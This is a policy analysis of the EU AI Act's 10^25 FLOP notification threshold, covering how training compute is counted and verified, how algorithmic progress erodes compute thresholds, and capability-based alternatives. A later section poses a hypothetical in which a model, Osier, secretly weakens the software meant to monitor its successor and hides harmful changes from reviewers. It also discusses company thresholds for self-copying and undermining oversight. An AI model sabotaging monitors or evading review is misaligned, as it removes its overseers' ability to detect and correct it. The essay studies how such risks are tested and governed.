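*Synthetic data*, training material that an AI model has produced, can add a great deal to the total. Suppose a developer uses a model with 400 billion active parameters to write 10 trillion tokens and keeps the best tenth. Generating text needs only forward passes, at two operations per parameter per token, but the developer must count all the tokens, including those it discards. The total is 8 × 10^24 FLOP, four-fifths of the threshold, before the new model has trained on any of the data.

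The Commission does not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is already public, because a developer may be unable to tell such data from other public data. Erben and colleagues would have left out all reusable synthetic data, public or private, because it works much like text written by people and auditors would struggle to identify it. Their approach is easier to check, but the Commission followed Recital 111 of the AI Act, which lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count. As a result, two developers could train identical models on identical text and correctly report different totals, if one generated the text itself and the other found it already public.

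The annex doesn't mention *reinforcement learning* by name. In this kind of training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a person or program scores them, and the developer adjusts the model to make the better attempts more likely. The compute used for the adjustments clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts almost certainly counts too, since they contribute to the model's capabilities and developers rarely publish them. If a separate model scores the attempts, the exemption covers only the compute used to train that model, so the compute used to run it probably counts.

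Leaving out the attempts could make the total far too low. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move and about 10^11 to learn from it. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the compute. The imbalance is likely to be much smaller for language models, but the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20% of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run. By the study's rough estimate, supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, in which the model learned from example answers, took only about 1% as much compute as the main run.

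The annex covers failed experiments but does not specifically discuss abandoned training runs. If a developer abandons a run after three weeks and starts from scratch, the compute from those weeks probably does not count, because the new run keeps only what the developer learned. If the developer continues from the partly trained weights, the earlier compute counts because it contributed to the final model.

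The disagreement is larger for merged models. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 2 × 10^24 FLOP each and combines all their weights into one mixture of experts. The Commission's wording suggests adding up the compute, which gives 2 × 10^25, twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using the largest single figure, because ten models joined together are not ten times as capable. That gives 2 × 10^24, so the developer would not have to give notice. They concede that developers could use their rule to hide compute.

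Someone who starts from another company's weights may not know how much compute to add for the original training. Chen and colleagues started from Qwen weights and estimate that the final training run for their largest model cost less than $450,000. The company behind Qwen had almost certainly used far more compute to produce those weights.

The exclusions are also hard to apply when compute is counted from chips, because that method includes everything the machines do, even tests and failed experiments on the same cluster. For example, a developer may save memory by discarding the results of the forward pass and computing them again during the backward pass. If it repeats the whole forward pass, the chips perform eight operations per parameter per token, but only six count, so the chip count would be a third higher than the figure the developer should report. Erben and colleagues prefer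 counting from chips for regulation because it is simple and reveals fewer trade secrets, but they advise against excluding particular techniques because the chip count would still include them.

The Commission accepts an estimate if, in the provider's best judgment, it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP, the true total could therefore be anywhere from 5.6 × 10^24 to 1.04 × 10^25. More generally, a model with a reported figure between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold, even if its provider has been careful and honest.

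### Checking against the developer's records

The EU, the United States and the United Kingdom have relied on compute figures that developers report themselves. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that none of them had set up an independent technical way to verify those figures. Suppliers of chips, data-center space and electricity have some evidence of a training run, but that evidence is hard to turn into a precise compute figure.

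The easiest check is to ask the developer for the inputs to both formulas and see whether the results agree. The AI Act already requires providers to document their compute, training time and energy consumption, and the Commission can demand the documents. The Commission could also use the energy figure to make a third estimate. Erben and colleagues consider this check highly feasible, but it can only show that the developer's figures are consistent with one another, so a developer that falsified all of them to match would pass.

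The check is also coarse. The study's example of an implausible mismatch is a more than tenfold difference, and honest estimates can differ by a factor of two. If a developer reported 9 × 10^24 FLOP for a run that really took 1.8 × 10^25, the discrepancy alone would not prove anything was wrong. The Commission could ask for a fuller explanation, but that would also come from the developer.

A regulator could also compare a model's test scores with its reported compute and investigate models that score unusually well for the amount reported. This check doesn't need the developer's cooperation, but it can't distinguish a developer that underreported its compute from one that found a more efficient way to train.

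### Checking with cloud providers and chips

Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which record who used how many chips and for how long. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes auditing these companies' allocation logs, billing records and usage figures, and applying the same chip formula to each customer. The audits are meant to enforce limits on how much compute certain customers can rent, but they would work equally well for a training threshold.

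For the invented model, such records would be enough to show that it crossed the EU threshold. They would show 20,000 chips in use for 52 days, which amounts to between 1.8 × 10^25 and 5.4 × 10^25 FLOP at 20% to 60% utilization. If the records showed the same chips in use for only 14.5 days, the range would be 5 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the threshold falls within that range, the regulator would need to know the actual utilization to tell whether the model had crossed it.

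The regulator would also need to know that the chips were training a model and not running a finished one for users or simulating the climate. Software can often identify training from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari reports that classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody has systematically tested them against customers who disguise their work. Electricity meters can reveal a large computing load but not its purpose, and no published study gives the rate of false alarms.

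Cloud records also have more basic gaps. They do not cover a developer's own data centers, and one cloud company can't see what a customer does with another. Where the developer and the cloud provider belong to the same company, the records are hardly independent. About three-quarters of data centers are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues found it unclear whether the AI Act gives regulators access to cloud providers' data at all. They suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud providers for records to support their own figures. This could give honest developers an easy way to prove what they report.

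Meters inside the chips would measure compute more directly. Nvidia's H100 already has counters that track operations, but they are meant for debugging, and whoever controls the chip's low-level software can access them. A tamper-resistant meter needs new hardware. One design that Ansari describes would take up less than 1% of an H100, but no working prototype exists. According to research he cites, leading chip firms would need an estimated 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into wide enough use.

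These methods could also help find undeclared training runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that data centers keep a register of their workloads and account for enough of their chip time to show that no large training run could be hidden in the rest. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) would add devices that sample the traffic between chips. If a data center were hiding a run, its declared work might appear unnecessarily slow or use more power than it should. Both proposals are for agreements between countries that distrust each other, and using them to enforce a two-week notice would be a heavy burden.

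### How much depends on the developer's word

When a model is at several times the threshold, as Osier is, the regulator does not have to take much on trust. A rough count of chips and days is enough, because the model would still be over the threshold if the count were off by a factor of two.

When a model is near the threshold, the Commission has to rely on the developer's own count. Cloud records leave too wide a range, and only the developer knows how much synthetic data it threw away, which experiments failed, or how many of the chips' operations were repeats. False reporting is risky because the Commission can demand documents and impose fines. But a developer may stay below 10^25 without lying if it resolves every doubtful question in its own favor and can defend each choice. It would be hard to distinguish this from deliberate undercounting.

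These close cases may not be rare. In April 2026, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months. The largest developers' models will be far above it, so disputes over counting will mostly concern smaller developers and cheaper models. In a close case, the Commission may do better to test the model's capabilities than to argue over the last 10% of its compute, since it can designate a sufficiently capable model regardless of the count.

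## How well does training compute identify the most capable models?

Even an exact compute figure helps a regulator only if compute tracks capability, which it roughly does. A threshold of 10^25 FLOP still separates a few dozen large models from thousands of others, but compute is a weak guide to which of the large models are most capable. A fixed threshold also becomes less accurate over time, because developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute, while the largest training runs keep growing.

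### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler made the fullest case for compute thresholds in 2024. Besides citing the practical advantages of compute, they argue that more compute lowers a model's *loss*, its error in predicting text, and that lower loss tends to go with greater capability. They argue that greater capability tends to bring greater risk, because people can misuse the model in more ways, rely on it more heavily, and suffer more if it is misaligned.

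Training compute is an imperfect guide to a model's capabilities and risk. On some tasks, larger models did worse, though performance sometimes improved again with further scaling. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to misuse it and how well society can cope with an attack.

Heim and Koessler accept training compute as a first filter, though it is a crude proxy, because a notice and a closer look impose little burden. They want more burdensome safeguards to wait for better evidence, such as capability tests. Other regulators also start with numbers that don't measure harm. The US Environmental Protection Agency begins an ecological risk assessment by checking whether a contaminant's concentration exceeds a set level, and studies the danger in depth only if it does. The EU identifies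 the largest online platforms by counting users, with a threshold of 45 million a month.

### The case against

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, called the existing thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Much of her evidence concerns small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperformed Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperformed BLOOM 176B with 4.5% as many parameters. On a public leaderboard for open models, the best score among models with up to 13 billion parameters rose from about 39% to 77% in two years. She attributes these gains to better data and training methods, and to techniques such as tool use that add little or no training compute.

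These comparisons are weaker evidence against compute than they look, because training compute depends on the amount of training data as well as the number of parameters. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, about the same as a model with 176 billion parameters trained on 680 billion tokens. The smaller models that did better were also newer than the larger ones. The examples show that methods improve quickly, which matters a great deal for a fixed threshold. They don't show that a developer using today's methods can cut compute without losing capability, and Heim and Koessler deny that it can.

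Hooker's argument about prediction is stronger. Scaling laws predict loss much better than they predict particular abilities, so nobody could say in advance what a model would be able to do at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, and the policies that use those thresholds included no explanation for the choice. Heim and Koessler accept this uncertainty but draw the opposite conclusion. Because nobody knows where the danger starts, they want regulators to examine the largest models as a precaution and move the threshold as they learn more.

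Compute can also be high for reasons unrelated to danger. Hooker points out that a model needs more compute for each additional language it covers. The American executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, and xTrimoPGLM exceeded it by a factor of six without clearly being riskier than its predecessors.

Her example most relevant to misalignment is of two models with the same training compute, only one of which has had safety training. A compute threshold treats them alike. Defenders of using compute as a first filter can reply only that later tests should distinguish the two, so the threshold alone can't be used to tell whether a model is prone to misbehave.

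### What has changed since 2024

When GPT-4 was the standard of comparison, Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* answered critics by arguing that the leading language models had consistently been the ones with the most training compute. This no longer holds as a general rule. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 does better on a range of benchmarks. The research institute Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI's decision to scale up the later stages of training on a smaller model. It does so in an article listed in its *AI software progress*, and predicts in the article's title that GPT-6 will probably not repeat the pattern.

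OpenAI's o3 is a clearer case of capability that came from later training. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that o3 and the older GPT-4o had roughly the same loss after *pretraining*, the main stage in which a model learns to predict text. But o3 scored 149 for capability and GPT-4o scored 127, on what appears to be Epoch AI's index. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

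This has made part of the 2024 defense outdated. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to count only pretraining compute, because later training usually added only about 1% more compute, and at most about 14% in language models. They knew that later improvements could have the same effect as a five- to twentyfold increase in compute, but doubted that these would let a model skip several generations. The EU also counts later training, which now looks like the better choice. This doesn't solve the whole problem, since a FLOP of reinforcement learning may add much more or much less capability than a FLOP of pretraining.

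OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies use pretraining loss to set common limits on their progress. Loss reflects better data and algorithms as well as compute, so it would capture some improvements that a FLOP count misses. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that loss is an excellent research tool but has drawbacks as a basis for limits. Pretraining loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning at all. Lorica notes Anthropic's concern that a limit on pretraining would push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. If so, neither pretraining compute nor pretraining loss may cover the stage of training that matters most for misalignment.

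### How algorithmic progress wears down a threshold

*Algorithmic progress* is the usual name for the fall in the compute needed to reach a given capability, though better data accounts for much of it. If the compute needed falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C* FLOP today will take this much after *t* years:

compute needed = *C* / *r*^*t*

Suppose a capability takes 10^26 FLOP to train today and the requirement falls threefold a year. In a little over two years, a developer could reach the same capability with less than 10^25 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

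The latest estimate from Epoch AI is much faster than threefold. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, published in February 2026, Anson Ho gives a best guess of about tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true rate is between twofold and fiftyfold. The estimate covers all training compute, including the later stages, and is Ho's own view rather than the institute's. The range makes an enormous difference to how long a threshold lasts:

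| Yearly fall in compute needed | Needed after one year | Needed after two years | Time until 10^25 is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 5 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.1 years |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 10^25 | 10^24 | 1 year |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 2 × 10^24 | 4 × 10^22 | 7 months |

Other estimates of algorithmic progress vary just as widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 study that found a two- to sixfold improvement per year, while MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suggests the rate might be 60-fold.

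The scatter comes largely from the method. Researchers choose a level of capability, find the models that reached it with less and less compute, and measure how fast the required compute falls. Developers often keep their compute secret, so each trend line may be fitted to only a handful of models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless version of this approach could extrapolate a fivefold saving in a single month to an improvement of 5^12 a year, or more than 200 million times.

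Researchers also disagree about where the savings in training compute come from. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with each year's published methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, and better models reduced it 3.7-fold. Together, that is a reduction of about 44-fold in six years, or a little under twofold a year. Their runs used at most 10^19 FLOP, a millionth of the EU threshold, and left out reinforcement learning, so the figure may well be too low for the largest models.

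*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) found that some improvements save more compute in larger training runs. According to Epoch AI, replacing an older design with the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed 6.3-fold at 10^15 FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10^16. Much of the measured progress may therefore come from larger runs rather than new ideas. A developer that stayed below a threshold would then gain less than the headline rates of progress suggest, and the threshold would stay useful for longer. But the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the conclusion depends on extrapolating the results to 10^23. Ho also notes that capabilities rose in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute, which the theory does not easily explain.

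The rate may now be rising. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed figures OpenAI published for 13 of its models and found that loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Loss figures alone can't show how much of this came from better methods and how much from more compute. The evidence for Anthropic is more direct. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's research for 11 weeks. According to the summary in Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not explain it. Estimates of the speed-up ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't easily check these estimates, because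 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes as most informative.

If progress continues, lowering the threshold will work only for a while. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that dangerous models would eventually need so little compute that developers could train them on small clusters nobody monitors. If one consumer graphics chip were enough, no compute threshold could identify them.

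### Capable models below the line

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some at the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP. A duty to notify at 10^26, like the one in the revoked executive order, would not have covered them. California uses the same threshold, which it reviews.

The disclosure is less informative about the EU threshold, because a model can be below 10^26 and still well above 10^25. It is also a company's account of its own models, and it supports that company's argument for a lower threshold in US law. Still, it is the strongest public evidence that one of the world's best models can fall below a compute threshold that lawmakers meant for the most advanced models.

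Open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, offer some evidence nearer to the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Epoch AI tested a way of estimating compute from benchmark scores on models whose true compute it knew. Qwen2.5 72B used 7.9 × 10^24 FLOP but scored like a model that had used 1.5 × 10^25. DeepSeek-V2 used 1.0 × 10^24 and scored like one that had used 4.6 × 10^24. The method is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, so the Qwen result could be noise. If the result is real, Qwen2.5 72B had the capability the EU expects at 10^25 FLOP but fell below the threshold, even with its compute counted correctly.

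Newer designs make training compute a less reliable guide to capability. The Qwen3.5 model that Chen and colleagues used as the base for Thomson has only 17 billion active parameters. By the usual formula, it would have needed about 98 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, more than six times as many as Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It therefore probably fell below the EU threshold, unless reinforcement learning or synthetic data added a great deal of compute.

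Some open-weight models already have capabilities that would interest a regulator regardless of their training compute. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each by studying security fixes that had not yet reached users. A regulator couldn't tell from this result whether the model's training compute was above or below 10^25 FLOP.

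### Outdated models above the line

Epoch AI's latest public list, which runs to about mid-2025, has 33 models above 10^25 FLOP and another 22 that might be. The number must be higher now. The list includes models that were near the frontier at release but are now far behind it, such as the original GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP.

The best score on Epoch AI's capabilities index has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, according to its *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, the best model of mid-2025 would be about 20 points behind the top score by November 2026, and nearly every other model on the list would be further behind. GPT-4o, with an estimated 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, is an extreme case. If its score of 127 is on the same index, it is 47 points behind Claude Fable 5.2, which Bogaart and colleagues put at 174. That gap is more than three years of progress at the recent rate.

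This overstates how many *notices* are false alarms. A provider notifies once for each model, usually when the model is new, and a new model trained with 10^25 FLOP benefits from the latest methods. GPT-4, for example, would have been a sensible model to report in 2023. But the other duties last longer. A provider must keep assessing a model's risks throughout its life, even after much better models are available.

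The number of models above any fixed compute threshold also grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave median forecasts of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP (range 103 to 306) and 81 above 10^26 by the end of 2028. Epoch AI counted xAI's Grok-3, from February 2025, as the first model above 10^26, and projected about 30 by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. Both forecasts extrapolate from past trends in compute, so the counts above 10^26 may turn out lower if most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below that level, as McCandlish said.

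### The dispute over where to put the line

In the EU, most of the pressure has been to raise the threshold. France and Germany wanted a higher one to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The European Commission planned to brief member states in September 2025, but Bertuzzi later reported that it had not committed to a change by April 2026. The Commission still lists the threshold as under review.

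The Act leaves open whether the threshold should rise or fall. Article 51(3) requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to "reflect the state of the art", and mentions algorithmic improvements and hardware efficiency as reasons. Heim and Koessler read the law as aiming at whichever models are most advanced at the time, so the threshold should follow the frontier. Epoch AI finds that the compute behind leading language models grows about fivefold a year, which would take a threshold of 10^25 to 2.5 × 10^26 in two years. But if the aim is to find every model that can do a particular dangerous thing, the threshold should fall as that ability takes less compute to achieve. Ho's best guess would put it at 10^23 after the same two years, 2,500 times lower than a threshold that follows the frontier.

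Heim and Koessler add that algorithmic progress sets only an upper limit on how fast the threshold might need to fall. A given capability becomes less dangerous if society gets better at defending itself, for example because AI helps people fix software faster than it helps others attack it. The threshold could then stay where it is or even rise.

Anthropic has proposed a US federal threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected on 30 November 2026 that the cost would fall hardest on smaller firms and help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) puts the leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold. That figure is hard to reconcile with McCandlish's disclosure if it describes leading models in general. It is also about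 twice the largest known training run, xAI's Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Whether a model trained with 10^25 FLOP is cause for concern depends heavily on the rate of algorithmic progress. If algorithmic efficiency doubles each year, such a model could do what took 4 × 10^25 FLOP two years earlier, about the level of GPT-4o. Sacks would then have a strong case that the rules cover models far below the ones they are meant for. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, the model could do what would have taken 10^27 FLOP two years earlier, more than any known training run has used.

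Sacks is right that smaller companies can increasingly afford to cross the threshold. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^25 FLOP training run at about $7 million in 2024, on optimistic assumptions. Epoch AI estimates that AI chips' performance per dollar has risen about 49% a year since 2023, so the same run would cost about $3.2 million two years later. Limiting the rule to large developers answers much of this objection, depending on how the law defines "large". However, a small company could then train a dangerous model at 3 × 10^25 FLOP without telling anyone.

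### Why moving the line trades one error for another

Suppose developers train ten models in a year, and four of them have a capability the regulator needs to know about. Those four used 3 × 10^26, 1.5 × 10^26, 6 × 10^25 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The other six used 2 × 10^26, 4 × 10^25, 3 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25, 1.2 × 10^25 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Threshold | Notices | Dangerous models reported | Dangerous models missed | False alarms |
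|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10^25 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 10^24 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 6 |

Lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 catches one more dangerous model but also flags four more harmless ones. No compute threshold classifies all ten models correctly, because one of the dangerous models used less compute than five of the harmless ones.

The right compromise depends on how much work a notice creates. If a provider has to send only a compute figure and an explanation, four extra notices are justified if they find one more dangerous model. They are harder to justify if each one brings years of testing, risk assessment and security work. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a draft federal bill from Anthropic, leaked in October, that would have had independent evaluators check companies' models. Heim and Koessler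 argue that stricter requirements call for a higher threshold. Under the current EU rules, one threshold normally triggers both notice and the heavier duties. By Heim and Koessler's reasoning, the EU could ask for notice at 10^25 and start the heavier duties at a higher level, or after capability tests, which would meet much of the French and German complaint and keep early notice.

A threshold could also move automatically. Hooker suggests tying it to a percentile of the models released each year and combining compute with other measures in a risk index. Heim and Koessler mention a threshold at one-tenth of the compute of the largest training run, which would be 5 × 10^25 FLOP if Grok 4's is still the largest. This would keep the number of notices manageable, but one company's very large run would raise the threshold for everyone, so an efficient model could escape notification because a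 competitor had used more compute.

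## Can notification depend on measured capability instead?

A duty to notify could apply when a model shows a dangerous ability in tests, regardless of how much compute was used to train it. A developer could then not avoid notification by training a capable model with little compute. The largest AI companies already use capability thresholds to decide which safeguards a model needs. However, developers can test a model only after building it, the tests soon become too easy, and the company that would have to notify usually designs the test and judges the result.

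Koessler and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds as a first filter to select models for closer examination and precautions such as better security. Capability thresholds would be the main trigger for further safety measures, including urgent ones such as pausing development. Because estimates of risk are still unreliable, the researchers recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set the capability thresholds.

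### How to build a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues start from an acceptable level of risk, trace the ways a model could cause harm, and look for the capability at which the risk would become too great. Osier's developer could use the same steps to set a threshold for sabotage.

Notification based on measured capability would begin with a scenario, such as one in which engineers ask an AI model, Osier, to write part of the software that will monitor its successor, and Osier secretly weakens that software. To do this, Osier must be able to finish a long programming job while hiding a harmful change from reviewers and automated checks. The developer can test that ability by giving Osier 200 realistic jobs in a sealed copy of the developer's systems, telling it to hide a harmless marked change in each one, and counting how many changes get past the reviewers and checks. Because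 Osier is told to hide the changes, the test doesn't show whether it would do so unprompted.

The developer must then choose a passing level. A low success rate may sound safe, but a model that works every day gets many chances. If a share *s* of attempts succeed unnoticed, a share *d* are detected, and the rest fail harmlessly, the chance that Osier succeeds before anyone catches it is:

*s* / (*s* + *d*)

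This assumes that Osier keeps trying, that each attempt has the same odds, and that one detection is enough to stop it. If the developer detects 45% of attempts and 5% succeed, Osier has a 10% chance of succeeding before it is caught. A developer that would accept no more than that should set the passing level at 5%. If its monitoring caught only 15% of attempts, a 5% success rate would give Osier a 25% chance, and the passing level would have to fall to about 1.7% to bring the chance back to 10%. The right threshold depends on the safeguards as well as the model. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and paid less attention to how likely that was.

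The last step is to add a margin, because a test measures only what the testers got out of the model. Better prompts or tools might double Osier's success rate, and further training might raise it by another quarter before the next test. To stay below 5%, the developer should act when Osier scores 5% / (2 × 1.25), or 2%. That is only four successes in 200 jobs, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%, and sampling error alone could be as large as the whole margin. The developer would need to run many more jobs or set a lower alarm level.

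Companies have struggled with this step. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer for further scaling that its policy required. Its methods could not confidently predict that far ahead. Some tests had also left out basic ways to get better answers, such as letting the model reason step by step or try several times.

### Automated AI research as an example

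Several companies have a threshold for models that can do AI research themselves. This threshold matters for misalignment because such a model might help train its successors and produce much of the evidence about whether they are safe. A misaligned model could tamper with both the training and the evidence.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives two ways for a model to cross this threshold. One is that Anthropic's models become able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is that AI progress becomes twice as fast as the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI. Automation must plausibly account for much of this doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

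Doubling the pace is more demanding than it may sound, because it means making two years' progress in one. In the policy's example of a normal year, compute grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. At double the pace, the gain would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Making each researcher twice as productive might not be enough, because twice the research effort does not necessarily bring twice the progress.

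Anthropic has found it hard to tell whether its models have crossed this threshold. By February 2026 the tests for automated research had become too easy for them, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees to judge that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported that judgment.

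In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, but less than twofold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unpublished version of Anthropic's report was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it still considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would correspond to a 76-fold gain in a year, and crossing the threshold would take an 81-fold gain.

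No available method can reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the law had required notice at a factor of two, Anthropic could have defended either sending a notice or not. The measurement may not get easier. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

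### What the companies have promised

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. Most of the leading developers have defined their thresholds by capability, including Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI in its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework.

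| Policy | Thresholds that bear on misalignment | What the company must do | Notice to a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026 version) | Models with enough access and skill to carry out serious sabotage; automated AI research | Publish its assessment of the risk; for automated research, also log and check all critical AI development | No general commitment |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | "High" and "Critical" levels of AI self-improvement | Have adequate safeguards before release at High, and during development as well at Critical | No general commitment |
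| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | Automated AI research; enough awareness and stealth to undermine human control | Add safeguards and review the case for safety | Aims to share information if a model poses a serious public risk that safeguards have not dealt with |

Companies set thresholds for the same ability at different levels. Anthropic's automated-research threshold requires the pace of progress to double. A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level if it can fully automate AI research, for example by producing a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. OpenAI's High level is much lower, and requires a model to help every researcher about as much as a skilled mid-career engineer would. If a law required each company to report crossing its own threshold, the regulator would hear about similar models at very different times.

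OpenAI's 2025 framework also put some of the abilities most relevant to misalignment, including a model's ability to undermine safeguards and copy itself without permission, in a category for further research. A model that reached a certain level of those abilities did not by itself trigger a requirement for safeguards. Google DeepMind's stealth threshold is closer to the concern about misalignment, since it covers models that could get around basic oversight. But Google DeepMind's promise to inform governments is weaker, because the company decides whether the remaining risk is serious enough to tell them.

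Anthropic made a firmer promise in October 2024, when its policy committed it to notify a US government body if safety tests showed that a model needed more than the company's basic level of protection. This voluntary commitment tied notification to measured capability, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 of the policy do not include it. Anthropic now sends approved risk reports to its board and to its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, and publishes redacted versions.

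Anthropic's practice of reporting on misalignment also began with a capability threshold. Under its earlier policy, once a model could fully automate entry-level AI research, the company had to identify the most immediate risks from misalignment and explain how it had reduced them. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was a first report of this kind, written as practice before any model had reached the threshold. It found a very low but not negligible risk that the company's models would act on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

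Anthropic then found it increasingly hard to rule out that a new model had crossed the threshold. When it released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a misalignment report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold. It published one for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, although it had judged the model to be still below the threshold.

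Since then, Anthropic has moved to risk reports every three to six months. Between these reports, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than any model it has already analyzed. This is close to a threshold trigger for notification, and it covers unreleased models. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic itself makes that determination.

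### Why the risk was low

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) supports its judgment about misalignment with a chain of claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, the skills needed to do harm unnoticed. Others are that hidden, severe misalignment is very unlikely, and that Anthropic would probably catch or limit most of the harm if it occurred. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low" because of its models' recent cybersecurity incidents.

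In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which METR published in October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument. Their best guess was that the risk had indeed been low in July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

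METR's review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change any of its own conclusions. The reviewers had more information than the public but could not check Anthropic's evidence for themselves.

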